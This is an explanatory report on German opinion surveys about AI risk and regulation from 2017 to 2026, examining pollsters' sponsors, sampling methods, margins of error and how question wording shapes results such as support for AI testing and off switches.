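# German Public Opinion on AI Risk and Regulation: What the Surveys Show, 2017 to 2026

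## Who polls Germans about AI, and how to read a change between two polls

Pollsters have asked Germans about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They ask whether AI is more of an opportunity or a danger, whether people trust it, and whether it needs stricter rules. Most of the figures in the German press come from five bodies: the industry association Bitkom, the testing companies' association TÜV-Verband, the Allensbach Institute, the engineering academy acatech and the online pollster YouGov. Some of them carry out polls, and others are sponsors, meaning they commission and pay for them. When one body repeats a question over several years, the answers form a survey series, and only a series can show change.

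### The sponsors and what they want

Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, polls through its research arm, Bitkom Research, and openly states its views on regulation. In Bitkom's *Die Menschen wollen KI* (2020), a press release about a telephone survey of 1,004 people, Achim Berg, then the association's president, said that AI needed no new laws because the rules on discrimination and data protection already covered it. He also rejected an "Algorithmen-Tüv", a kind of roadworthiness test for algorithms. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) is milder in tone, asking politicians and business to apply the existing rules consistently and calling for a regulatory framework that favours innovation.

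The other large sponsor is the TÜV-Verband, which represents the companies that inspect Germany's cars and industrial plants and polls through the Forsa institute. It wants AI testing to become a business. When its managing director, Joachim Bühler, presented an AI survey in late 2024, he called for "a standardised leading market for AI testing and certification", according to Börsen-Zeitung's *TÜV calls for swift implementation of the EU AI Act in Germany*. One member company, TÜV Saarland, already offers a seal that certifies AI applications, which it advertises in the flyer *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025).

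Much of this interest depends on the EU AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. The law bans some practices and otherwise sets duties that increase with the risk of the use, with strict rules for AI in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An amendment of July 2026 postponed those strict rules to 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. The TÜV-Verband lobbied on that amendment from the viewpoint of independent testing bodies, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). It asked for testing structures to be built up quickly and for no loss of consumer protection.

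The Allensbach Institute (IfD Allensbach), which Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann founded in 1947, differs in that it works for clients. It offers them everything from designing the questionnaire to presenting the findings to the public. Deutsche Telekom, for instance, commissioned its study of AI assistants, *Fast Food Wissen und virtuelle Liebe. KI-Assistenten und wir*. The relevant interest in an Allensbach poll is therefore the client's, which changes from study to study. YouGov, a commercial pollster of British origin, also sells surveys.

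acatech has the least obvious stake. Its series TechnikRadar has recorded attitudes to technology since 2017, with Forsa doing the interviewing in 2026. acatech's *Was die Deutschen über Technik denken* (2026) describes the series as a basis for discussion and an early warning system for controversies about technology. An academy of engineers presumably cares how the public regards engineering, but it sells neither AI nor certificates.

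The survey methodologist Rainer Schnell, of the University of Duisburg-Essen, put "who paid, and why?" second on a list of twenty questions for journalists. His *Umfragen verstehen und beurteilen* (2019) reports that public clients account for less than 5 percent of the German market research industry's revenue, so nearly every poll has a commercial or political motive behind it. Schnell considers these motives legitimate, but he says that errors are more frequent in polls conducted for interest groups, and still more frequent in polls conducted by them, especially unsuitable samples and one-sided questions.

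The sponsor's influence is easiest to see in the choice of questions and headlines. In Bitkom's 2020 survey, 85 percent wanted AI systems thoroughly tested and approved before use, and 44 percent wanted to ban certain applications. The press release rounded the 85 percent up to "9 von 10" in its subheading and added that only half as many wanted bans. Berg concluded that people wanted control and safety, and that no new laws were necessary. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a large majority for compulsory approval, but Bitkom still published the 85 percent. Four years later the TÜV-Verband, whose members would profit from such tests, found 83 percent in favour of mandatory testing by independent organisations, and presented the figure alongside its call for a testing market. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, because the two questions differ in wording. But two sponsors with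 opposed interests got nearly the same answer, so it is unlikely that either distorted the data.

### Telephone and online samples

Polling organizations reach people in different ways. Bitkom polls by telephone. For its 2026 report, interviewers called landlines and mobile phones between mid-February and mid-March and spoke to 1,003 people aged 16 and over. Calling both matters because, as Schnell points out, neither alone reaches everybody.

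acatech's 2026 survey ran online, with 2,009 German speakers aged 16 and over whom Forsa selected at random. Forsa maintains an online panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys. Targobank's *Autostudie 2026* (2026), a study of car buyers that used this panel, puts its size at more than 150,000 active members and states that Forsa recruited all of them through representative telephone interviews. Nobody can simply sign up. YouGov's panel works the other way round, since its members volunteer. Allensbach relies mainly on face-to-face interviews, and Schnell lists it as an example of quota sampling, in which interviewers look for people who fit set numbers by age, sex and similar traits.

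Schnell considers this difference in selection more important than whether a survey is done by telephone or online. Researchers can calculate each person's chance of being chosen only if the sample is random, and Schnell takes the strict view that samples are arbitrary when interviewers pick the respondents or respondents pick themselves. As a warning, he cites YouGov's last estimate before the 2016 Brexit referendum, which was off by 4 points when the company claimed a margin of 3. One miss of that size is weak evidence against a method, but the theoretical objection doesn't depend on it.

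All these pollsters try to make their samples representative, meaning that they match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. They do this partly by weighting the answers. If people over 65 make up 25 percent of the population but only 20 percent of the respondents, the institute counts each of their answers 1.25 times. Bitkom weights its data to the microcensus, the Federal Statistical Office's large household survey. Weighting corrects imbalances in the traits that the institute has measured, but it may miss others. People who enjoy technology may be more willing to join an online panel, and weighting by age or region does not fully correct for that. Online samples can also miss people without internet access. Among Bitkom's respondents, the oldest are the most likely to see AI as a danger, so leaving out offline pensioners could make the public look more favorable to AI than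 it is.

Even with identical samples, telephone and online surveys can produce different answers. The best evidence comes from an American study, Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015), which randomly assigned 3,003 members of one panel to answer the same 60 questions by telephone or online. The results differed by 5.5 percentage points on average, with differences ranging from 0 to 18 points. On the telephone, 62 percent said they were "very satisfied" with their family life, compared with 44 percent online. The two groups differed by only one point on whether anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties. This pattern fits the explanation that people give more flattering or more polite answers when a person is listening.

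Saying whether you see AI as an opportunity is hardly embarrassing, so the effect on that question may well be small. The order of the answers could matter more. Pew Research Center notes that respondents without a firm opinion tend to pick the last option they hear on the telephone and the first one they read on a screen. Bitkom's question offers "Chance" (opportunity) first and "Gefahr" (danger) second. If interviewers read it out in that order, telephone answers would lean slightly towards "danger", and a move to an online form would shift them slightly towards "opportunity".

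### The margin of error

Chance moves every poll a little, because another 1,000 people would have given slightly different answers. For one share, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share, written as a decimal, and n the number of respondents. If an institute drew random samples again and again, about 95 in 100 would land within this distance of the true value. With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50 percent, the margin comes to 3.1 points either way. Because n stands under a square root, an institute has to interview four times as many people to halve the margin.

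A change between two polls carries the chance error of both. The margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2)

with the first poll's share and sample size in the first term and the second poll's in the second. If the two polls have equal margins, the result is that margin times the square root of 2, so 3 points become about 4.2. Say that 70 percent give an answer in one year and 66 percent in the next, with 1,000 respondents each time. The formula gives 4.1 points, and the fall of 4 could just about be chance.

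The formulas give these margins, in percentage points either way:

| Respondents in each poll | One share of 50% | One share of 70% | Change, shares near 50% | Change, shares near 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

With two samples of 1,000, a change of less than about 4 points may be due to chance. Changes within a single age group are less reliable, as the row for 200 respondents shows. Bitkom's stated margin of 3 points applies only to the full sample, and some of its charts are based on far fewer people. Its percentages on why people pay for AI come from 78 respondents, so the margin of error is up to 11 points.

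Weighting widens all these ranges, because a sample in which some answers count double and others half is less precise than its size suggests. If weighting makes 1,000 interviews in each poll only as precise as 700, the margin of error for a change near 50 percent grows from 4.4 to 5.2 points. The formulas assume random selection, so they are only a rough guide for quota samples and volunteer panels.

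Chance is only one source of error, and Schnell remarks that pollsters quote the margin for it mainly because it is easy to calculate. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the actual results and found that about 23 percent missed by more than the theoretical margin, where 5 percent should have. Morris puts the real uncertainty at roughly double the stated one. The doubling may not fully apply to polls about AI, because they do not have to guess who will turn out to vote. If an institute's method makes the public look 3 points too friendly to AI every year, subtracting one year's result from another's removes that error. A change within one series is therefore more informative than a gap between two pollsters, as long as the method stays the same.

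### Changes that come from the questionnaire

The question often changes between polls. Bitkom's share of AI users fell from 68 percent in 2025 to 58 percent in 2026, a drop far too large to be chance. But a note under the chart explains that the 2026 question was changed to ask about regular use, with answers running from daily to less than once a week. The two figures therefore can't reliably show whether fewer Germans use AI. Bitkom's own text omits 2025 and compares the 58 percent with the 40 percent of 2024, but the new question affects that comparison too.

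Smaller changes in wording can matter too. The Decoder reports that in one TÜV-Verband poll, Forsa asked people how much they trusted policy in Germany and Europe to limit the possible negative effects of AI through laws. The question assumes that AI could cause harm, and it asks about German and European policy together. If a later version changed either feature, its results would not be directly comparable with the earlier ones, even if both were reported under the same headline.

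Answer scales create the same problem. Bitkom asks whether AI is an opportunity or a danger and offers no middle answer. acatech lets people "neither agree nor disagree" with some statements and reports others as averages on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone with mixed feelings has to lean one way in Bitkom's poll but can stay neutral in acatech's, so the results can't be compared directly. If a pollster added a middle answer to an existing question, the shares on both sides would probably fall even if no one had changed their mind.

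How a poll handles "don't know" can also affect its results. Bitkom leaves it out of its chart, where 69 percent for opportunity and 27 percent for danger leave 4 percent unaccounted for. In Pew's experiment, the web form offered "Never heard of/Not sure" as an answer, but the telephone interviewers did not. For Senator Mitch McConnell, 44 percent gave no rating on the web and 38 percent on the telephone, while for famous figures such as Hillary Clinton the option made no difference. AI was once less familiar to Germans, too. The share of Bitkom's respondents who had never heard of it fell from 22 percent in 2017 to 5 percent in 2020, so part of any rise in an opinion over those years may come from people who previously had none.

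Earlier questions can also affect the answers to later ones. Schnell gives the example of an American poll in which the president's approval rating differs depending on whether the question about the economy comes before or after it. By the same logic, a survey with questions on deepfakes and false news before those on regulation may find more support for rules than one that opens with regulation. News events can have the same effect even when the questionnaire stays the same.

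When a pollster switches methods, the new results may not be comparable with the old ones. For years Pew's telephone polls had found that just under two thirds of Americans saw a lot of discrimination against gays and lesbians. In a 2014 experiment, Pew asked some people on the web and others by telephone. The figure was 48 percent on the web but still 62 percent by telephone.

Newspaper readers often can't detect any of this. The German press code asks papers to name a poll's sponsor and print the question. Schnell cites a count of 293 poll reports in four national dailies around the 2002 and 2005 elections. Of those reports, 56 percent named the sponsor and 45 percent gave the wording.

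## Bitkom: AI as opportunity or danger, 2017 to 2026

Since November 2017, Bitkom has repeatedly polled about 1,000 people on whether they see AI more as an opportunity or more as a danger. The standard wording is "Sehen Sie Künstliche Intelligenz eher als Chance oder eher als Gefahr?" In two polls, the question also included "ganz allgemein" (quite generally). The table gives the shares in percent. Dates up to February 2023 are publication dates, and later ones are interview dates.

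| Date | Respondents | Wording | Opportunity | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 1,006 | with "ganz allgemein" | 48 | 47 |
| February 2018 | 1,008 | standard | 55 | 41 |
| November 2018 | 1,007 | not printed | 62 | 35 |
| September 2020 | 1,004 | not printed | 68 | not given |
| February 2023 | 1,007 | standard | 73 | 24 |
| October to November 2023 | 1,004 | with "ganz allgemein" | 73 | 24 |
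| July to August 2024 | 1,007 | standard | 74 | 24 |
| March to April 2025 | 1,005 | not printed | 74 | 23 |
| February to March 2026 | 1,003 | standard | 69 | 27 |

Bitkom gave only the opportunity share in its 2020 press release. In the other polls, 2 to 5 percent of respondents gave no answer, so the 2020 danger share was probably between 27 and 30 percent. The 2024 danger share is the sum of two slices in Bitkom's chart, 17 and 7 percent. The table has no figures for 2021 or 2022, so it cannot show what Germans thought just before ChatGPT appeared.

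### Most of the rise came before ChatGPT

Bitkom's slides *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2017) show opinion almost evenly split, with the share who saw AI as an opportunity one point above the share who saw it as a danger. By September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, the opportunity share had risen 20 points to 68 percent. Its highest value since then is 74 percent, only 6 points more. The early rise came in three steps of 7, 7 and 6 points, and each exceeded its margin of error, which was between 4.2 and 4.4 points.

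The first increase is a little suspicious because it took less than three months. Bitkom's *Safer Internet Day 2018* (2018) put the opportunity share at 55 percent in early February. The question no longer included the words "ganz allgemein", and its position in the survey may also have changed. The 2017 slides show it before the lists of possible uses, while the 2018 slides show it last, after charts on preventing traffic jams and detecting diseases early. If the interviewers followed the order of the slides, people in 2018 had just been thinking about useful applications when they answered. However, the slides may not match the order of the questionnaire, and the share kept rising, reaching 62 percent by November in Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018).

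A bigger problem with the early figures is that 22 percent of respondents in 2017 had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". Only 5 percent gave no answer to the opportunity-or-danger question, so at least 17 percent chose a side without having heard the term before. Some of the 47 percent who chose "danger" were probably reacting to an unfamiliar, slightly sinister phrase. The share who had never heard of AI fell to 17 percent in February 2018 and 12 percent that November.

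In 2018 Bitkom attributed the better mood to everyday use, since 54 percent had by then used a voice assistant on their phone, up from 45 percent a year earlier. In 2020 Berg said that people who are better informed also see the opportunities. The years after ChatGPT's release give this idea little support. In summer 2024, 28 percent used generative AI (systems that produce text or images) at least now and then, or 40 percent counting people who had tried it once. By spring 2025 the figure was 67 percent, according to Bitkom's *KI-Nutzung boomt* (2025), but the opportunity share was 74 percent both times.

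Users think better of AI than non-users do. In 2025, 22 percent of users said they were afraid of it, compared with 70 percent of non-users. But people who like a technology also take it up first, so this gap could exist even if using AI changed nobody's mind. A fall in overall fear is one sign in Bitkom's favour. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 38 percent who were afraid in 2025, down from 44 percent in 2024. Using AI may have made people less afraid of it without making them see it as more promising.

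### The four answers of 2023

The charts from 2017 and 2018 show only two answers besides "don't know", but in February 2023 there were four. Bitkom's *Drei Viertel sehen Künstliche Intelligenz als Chance* (2023) reported that 26 percent saw AI exclusively as an opportunity, 47 percent more as an opportunity, 14 percent more as a danger and 10 percent exclusively as a danger. The 73 percent in the series is the sum of the first two figures.

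The answer scale may have changed between 2020 and 2023, but this probably has little effect on the series. The scale still has no middle answer, so anyone who leans towards opportunity is counted on the same side as before. The share without an answer was 3 percent in both November 2018 and February 2023. But the rise from 68 to 73 percent between 2020 and 2023 is only slightly larger than its margin of error of 4.0 points, and ChatGPT was launched in the same period. These figures don't show how much of the rise is due to the launch or to the possible change of scale.

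The second poll of 2023 gave the same result as the first. The methodology note in Bitkom's *Drei Viertel der Deutschen sehen KI als Chance* (2023) lists the minimum age as 18. This looks like a mistake, because Bitkom's *Große Mehrheit erwartet schon bald spürbare Veränderungen durch KI* (2024), which covers the same poll, lists it as 16, as in the other years.

In the two years after ChatGPT, Germans became less categorical about AI but not more positive. This change is visible in the four separate answers but not in the totals. Between February 2023 and spring 2025, the share who saw AI exclusively as an opportunity fell from 26 to 20 percent, and the share who saw it exclusively as a danger fell from 10 to 5 percent. Both changes are larger than chance would explain. The combined share for the two "more as" answers rose from 61 to 72 percent.

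### Is the fall from 74 to 69 percent real?

The opportunity share fell for the first time in spring 2026. Bitkom's *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026) described this as a slight increase in scepticism. With the formula for a change between two polls, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26/1,005 + 0.69 × 0.31/1,003) = 0.039

or 3.9 points. A fall of 5 points is therefore more than chance, but narrowly, and the true fall could be anything from about 1 to 9 points.

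Weighting brings the margin of error even closer to the 5-point drop in the opportunity share. If it leaves each sample only as precise as 700 interviews, the margin grows to 4.7 points, and at about 620 it reaches 5. The published shares of 74 and 69 percent are also rounded, so the unrounded drop could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points. The rise in the danger share from 23 to 27 percent adds little evidence because it mostly reflects the same shift in opinion.

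A better test compares the 2026 figure with all four polls from 2023 to 2025, which gave nearly identical results. Across their 4,023 respondents, an average of 73.5 percent saw AI as an opportunity. The 2026 figure is 4.5 points lower. The margin of error for that difference is 3.2 points, or 3.8 with the same allowance for weighting, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The remaining possible explanation for the fall is a change in the questionnaire. Bitkom used the same wording in 2026 as in 2024 and again polled by telephone, but its publications for 2026 give only the totals for opportunity and danger, so it is unclear whether interviewers still offered four answers. The fall is probably real, and it returns the opportunity share to about its 2020 level.

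### Who would rather live without AI

The differences between age groups are much larger than any recent change over time. In spring 2026, Bitkom found that 81 percent of people aged 16 to 29 saw AI as an opportunity, compared with 74 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 67 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 58 percent of those aged 65 and over. The 23-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups would be well outside the margin of error, about 9 points, even if each group had only 200 people. AI use follows a similar pattern, with about three quarters of the two younger groups using it at least occasionally, compared with 30 percent of the oldest.

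In the same poll, 42 percent said they would rather live in a world without AI. Bitkom's *KI macht Spaß* (2026) puts the figure at 32 percent among users and 58 percent among non-users. Since 69 percent saw AI as an opportunity, at least 11 percent of respondents must have held both views. Headlines based on the 69 percent tend to miss that some people who see AI as an opportunity would still prefer a world without it.

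The share who preferred a world without AI seems to have risen by 5 points from 37 percent in 2024, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the 2024 figure counts people who said that the statement applied "fully" or "somewhat", while in 2026 respondents could choose several statements from a list.

Bitkom's figures on use are even harder to compare, because Bitkom defined users differently across the three bars in its chart. The fall from 68 percent in 2025 to 58 percent in 2026 reflects a changed question, and the 2026 question also covered AI of any kind, while the earlier ones covered only generative AI. The 40 percent for 2024 includes the 12 percent who had tried generative AI only once. Wording had already made a large difference in 2017. That year, 50 percent said they had used devices or applications based on AI, but the figure was 73 percent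 when Bitkom asked about simple applications such as translation programs and voice assistants.

### What people worried about in 2025 and 2026

Bitkom also asked people which worries they had about AI, and they could name several. The chart in Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) has ten answers for 2026 but only nine values for 2025. The new answer must be one of the two at the top of the list: false information that is hard to recognise, or too few rules and controls. Each stood at 50 percent in 2026, and neither has a safe comparison with the year before. The others do:

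| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is getting too much power | 44 | 49 |
| My personal data are not safe | 49 | 43 |
| AI is often opaque | 51 | 42 |
| AI gives wrong results | 38 | 41 |
| AI manipulates me | 34 | 27 |
| Using AI makes me stupid | 18 | 24 |
| AI discriminates against people | 20 | 18 |
| I have no worries | 5 | 11 |

Only the changes for wrong results and discrimination are small enough to be chance, although the rise in worry about AI's power is only just larger than its margin of error of 4.4 points. Worries about data, opacity and manipulation all declined, perhaps because people had got used to the products. Worries about AI's power and about losing one's own abilities grew. Oddly, the share of people without any worries doubled in the same year that more people called AI a danger. Opinion may be starting to divide, but two polls are not enough to establish that.

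The share of people who said that AI was already changing society rose from 19 percent in November 2018 to 28 percent in early 2023, 32 percent in 2025 and 42 percent in 2026.

### Extinction and the off switch: the November 2026 poll

On 10 November 2026 Bitkom published *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a poll of 1,006 people with much more dramatic questions. IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026), the fullest press account, reports that 49 percent feared that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. The figure was 61 percent among people aged 65 and over and 34 percent among those aged 16 to 29. It also reports that 80 percent of respondents saw AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity, and 92 percent wanted an off switch for all AI systems. According to manage it's *Not-Aus für KI*, support for the switch was above 90 percent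 in every age group.

IT Finanzmagazin doesn't give the interview dates or the exact questions, and the wording matters a great deal here. Someone might reasonably say they fear that AI "could" wipe out humanity whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 90 percent. The figure measures how many people find the idea frightening, but not how likely they think it is or when they think it might happen.

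This kind of fear is not new. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, 54 percent of respondents agreed that AI would one day turn against humans. In 2024, 48 percent thought that it would eventually take control of them. These statements differ too much to show a trend, but about half of the respondents agreed each time. Where Bitkom did repeat a statement, fear declined. The share who were afraid that machines would take away people's power to decide for themselves fell from 46 percent in 2020 to 35 percent in 2023.

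Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, blamed both "theoretical alarmism" and the many safety incidents for destroying trust. He may be right, but we could only tell by asking the same survey question more than once.

The poll also found that 56 percent saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity, 13 points below the 69 percent who saw AI as an opportunity in the spring. The difference is far too large for chance, with a margin of 4.2 points, but the questions were not the same. The November question was about humanity and gave "risk" as the alternative, while the spring question was about AI in general and gave "danger". A person who expects AI to help with work and medicine may still be uneasy about its effect on humanity. And if the interviewers had already asked about extinction and off switches, they had put people in mind of the worst case. Opinion may well have worsened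 between the two polls, but the two figures can't show by how much. The familiar age gap appeared again, with 66 percent of the youngest group choosing opportunity, compared with 49 percent of the oldest.

Asked separately about AI systems that plan, decide and act independently, 47 percent of respondents were confident and 49 percent worried. Among those aged 16 to 29, 58 percent were confident, as were 57 percent of those aged 30 to 49. Among people aged 65 and over, 62 percent were mainly worried.

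### What Bitkom asked about rules

Over the years Bitkom has found majorities for strict testing, for looser regulation and for stricter regulation:

| Date | Statement | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | There should be binding international agreements on the use of AI | 72 |
| September 2020 | AI should undergo especially thorough tests and need approval before use | 85 |
| February 2023 | The same | 88 |
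| September 2020 | Germany should ban AI in certain areas | 44 |
| February 2023 | The same | 34 |
| Spring 2025 | Germany should loosen AI regulation to become more competitive | 56 |
| Spring 2026 | Worried about too few rules and controls | 50 |
| November 2026 | There should be stricter rules for especially capable AI | 85 |

Much of the variation comes from what the statements mention and what they leave out. The one on testing offers safety without mentioning drawbacks such as higher costs or a later launch, so there is little reason to disagree. The 2025 statement mentions a benefit, competitiveness, but no protection that people would have to give up for it. Bitkom also presented it as one of several wishes for the new federal government's economic policy, which makes it easy to think of jobs and growth. The 50 percent of spring 2026 chose their answer from a list of worries that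 did not include too many rules, so the other half were not necessarily content with the rules or in favour of fewer. In November 2026, the words "especially capable" already suggested something that needs watching.

The 56 percent for looser regulation in 2025 and the 85 percent for stricter rules in 2026 therefore do not prove that opinion reversed. If opinion had not changed between the two polls, at least 41 percent of people would agree with both statements. They could consistently want fewer rules for a company's customer service chatbot and more for the most powerful systems.

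Bitkom repeated only two of the statements, so only those can be compared over time. Between 2020 and 2023, support for testing rose from 85 to 88 percent, which is within the range of chance. Support for banning certain uses fell from 44 to 34 percent, which is outside that range.

Bitkom's tone has changed more than these figures. In November 2023 it cited the 73 percent who saw AI as an opportunity and warned against extra tiers of rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Three years later it published the finding that 85 percent favored stricter rules for especially capable AI. Wintergerst said that safety now needed attention alongside performance, and he welcomed the government's AI safety institute, AISI Deutschland.

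## TÜV-Verband, Allensbach and acatech: trust in AI and support for rules

The TÜV-Verband first polled Germans about generative AI in spring 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, and has repeated the poll every autumn since. Forsa surveys about 1,000 people aged 16 and over for each autumn edition. The association had asked about AI before, but the market research company Statista ran its 2021 study, as datensicherheit.de's *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Fahrzeug’* (2022) records. In that study, three in four people wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. Its topics were so different from those of the later polls that the series really starts in 2023.

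| Interviews | Respondents | Have used generative AI (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | not given | 23 |
| October 2023 | 1,008 | 37 |
| October 2024 | 1,001 | 53 |
| October 2025 | about 1,000 | 65 |
| October to November 2026 | 1,009 | 81 |

The German press agency dpa covered both 2023 polls in *One year of ChatGPT*. *Gesundheitsdaten, Finanzen, Passwörter* (Ilina, 2026) gives the latest interview dates, 27 October to 6 November 2026. The fullest account of the 2025 edition is ZNetwork's *What Germans Think About AI*, which doesn't name the sponsor, but its usage figures match the TÜV-Verband's in every year.

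### Many more users, but little sign of more trust

Each rise in use is far larger than chance would explain, but a change in the question's wording may account for part of the first one or two. According to dpa, the 37 percent in October 2023 had used ChatGPT, while Börsen-Zeitung describes them as users of generative AI in general. If Forsa asked only about ChatGPT in 2023 and about all such systems in 2024, some of the increase would be due to the broader question.

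The measure is also cumulative. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back still counts as a user in 2026, so the share can hardly fall. This may be why other polls show a less steady rise. *The hype surrounding generative AI is levelling off*, from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, reported two years after ChatGPT's release that use had stayed at the previous year's level, while the TÜV-Verband found a rise of 16 points at about the same time.

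In the latest poll, use of generative AI had grown fastest among older people. *TÜV-KI-Studie 2026* (Neiss, 2026) reports that the share of people aged 65 and over who had used it rose from 35 to 61 percent within a year. Even if each poll had only 200 people in this age group, the margin of error for the change would be about 9 points, well below the 26-point rise. But Forsa ran the 2026 poll online, which excluded pensioners without internet access, so 61 percent is probably too high for the whole age group.

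Trust is harder to follow. In October 2023, 56 percent had no confidence in the results of generative AI. That figure covers all respondents, and since only 37 percent had used ChatGPT, at least 19 percent distrusted the results without having used it. Later figures cover users only. Among them, the share who trusted the answers rose from 48 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2025. The number of users follows from the table, about 530 in 2024 and 650 in 2025, and gives a margin of error of

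1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52/530 + 0.53 × 0.47/650) = 0.057

or 5.7 points. The rise of 5 points could therefore be chance. The two groups of users were not the same, either. People who start using AI late are perhaps more sceptical than those who started early, and in that case the average could stay flat while long-standing users became more trusting.

People's behaviour has changed more clearly than their trust. In 2025, 86 percent said they had never entered personal or confidential data into an AI program. A year later, 30 percent of users had shared such information about themselves or others. The 2026 wording is a little broader because it covers information about other people, but that probably doesn't explain why the share doubled. Of the 248 people who had shared such information, 57 percent had shared health data and 2 percent passwords or other login details.

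In the same poll, 85 percent of all respondents had "very great" or "rather great" concerns about giving personal data to AI services, while only 43 percent in Bitkom's spring poll worried about their data. The question format probably explains the difference. The TÜV-Verband asked everyone how great their concerns were, while Bitkom's respondents had to pick data from a list of worries. Somebody who expresses unease about data protection when asked directly may leave it off a list if AI's growing power seems more pressing. In the TÜV-Verband poll, 61 percent of users had avoided a service or function because of data concerns, which is a better test of how much those concerns matter.

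### False news and manipulation

Far more people worry about AI's effect on public debate than distrust its answers. In 2024, 83 percent believed that AI greatly accelerates the spread of false information, according to The Decoder's *Majority of Germans use AI, but skepticism remains high*. The share was the same in 2025.

The other 2024 figure is less certain because the press reported two versions. According to The Decoder, 87 percent feared that fake images and videos could manipulate voters. According to Börsen-Zeitung, the same 87 percent feared they would not recognise such fakes. The difference matters because a person can be confident of spotting a deepfake and still expect it to fool others. Seventy-seven percent said they could not check whether news on the internet was true.

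Agreement fell as the statements became more political. In 2025, 91 percent said AI makes it harder to tell real content from manipulated content, 73 percent thought it has a bad influence on how people form political opinions, and 49 percent saw it as a threat to democracy. Some of this worry comes from experience, since 51 percent had come across manipulated AI videos of real people.

Forsa asked about democracy again in September 2026, this time for the broadcasters RTL and ntv. A large majority saw the possible misuse of AI as a danger to democracy, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Umfrage* (2026). This is not good evidence that alarm grew after the 49 percent of 2025, because it is easier to agree that misuse could endanger democracy than that AI itself does.

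### Where the 83 percent for regulation comes from

The TÜV-Verband's best-known figure on rules is that 83 percent of Germans want AI regulated. It first appeared in an undated press release, *Große Mehrheit fordert gesetzliche Vorgaben für sichere KI*, which must predate the EU AI Act because it called for the law to be passed quickly. dpa's report dates the figure to the autumn 2023 poll.

The number is easy to misplace, because 83 percent turned up again in 2024 and in 2025, each time for a different statement on rules:

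| Edition | Statement | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | There should be legal requirements for the safe use of AI | 83 |
| Autumn 2024 | Mandatory safety tests of AI by independent organisations are important | 83 |
| Autumn 2025 | Mandatory safety and quality tests by independent organisations are important | 80 |
| Autumn 2025 | European regulation is necessary for developing and using AI responsibly | 83 |
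| Autumn 2025 | The EU should ban AI altogether | 17 |
| Autumn 2026 | Independent organisations should have to test high-risk AI before its use | 94 |
| Autumn 2026 | Voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies are important | 73 |

The statements are paraphrases of press accounts, so the original German may differ in detail. Only the two on independent tests in 2024 and 2025 are similar enough to compare, and the fall from 83 to 80 percent is within the 3.4-point margin of error. Support for labelling was just as steady, at 90 and 89 percent. These polls provide no evidence that demand for rules changed between 2023 and 2025.

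The question format probably makes all the figures rather high. Statista's *Opinions on the legal framework of the use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) gives the wording of the spring 2023 edition, in which respondents rated how far they agreed with several statements on a "possible policy framework". The published shares combine those who agreed "totally" and "mostly". If later editions used the same format, the 83 percent includes both people with a firm conviction and people who merely saw no reason to object.

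### Wanting rules without knowing the law or trusting its makers

In October 2024, about two months after the EU AI Act came into force, 72 percent of respondents had never heard of it. In the same poll, 45 percent had little trust and 23 percent had none that policy in Germany and Europe would limit the possible harms of AI through laws. Both results appear in The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*.

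The 83 percent who wanted compulsory tests must include many people who had little trust in policy or had never heard of the law. At least 51 percent of respondents wanted the tests and had little or no trust in policy. At least 23 percent of respondents wanted the tests, had little or no trust in policy and had never heard of the law (83 + 72 + 68 − 200).

These answers are consistent. The question on trust was about whether politicians would manage to limit harm, so a person who answered "none" expected too little protection. That is a reason to want binding rules, or at least not to leave the matter to companies. The question on tests also named independent organisations as the testers, so a respondent could support the tests while thinking poorly of ministers and members of parliament.

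The 72 percent figure also comes from a narrow question. Forsa asked whether people had ever heard of the European AI regulation, giving its English short name. Some respondents may have known that the EU was making rules for AI without recognising the name, and some who recognised it may have known nothing else about the regulation. Either way, most people who supported regulation in 2024 cannot have been endorsing the AI Act in particular.

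The Decoder concludes that the distrust is about politics in general and has little to do with AI policy. An earlier survey by the Centre for AI Risks & Impacts (KIRA) supports this. bidt's *Little trust in the state when it comes to AI regulation* reports that KIRA surveyed 2,500 adults in April 2023, long before the AI Act became law, and also found little trust in the state to regulate AI. The finished law cannot have caused distrust that already existed. KIRA also does not sell tests, which makes it less likely that the TÜV-Verband's choice of questions produced the result. Comparing trust in policy between people who had heard of the AI Act and people who had not would test The Decoder's conclusion directly.

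### The TÜV-Verband's question and Bitkom's

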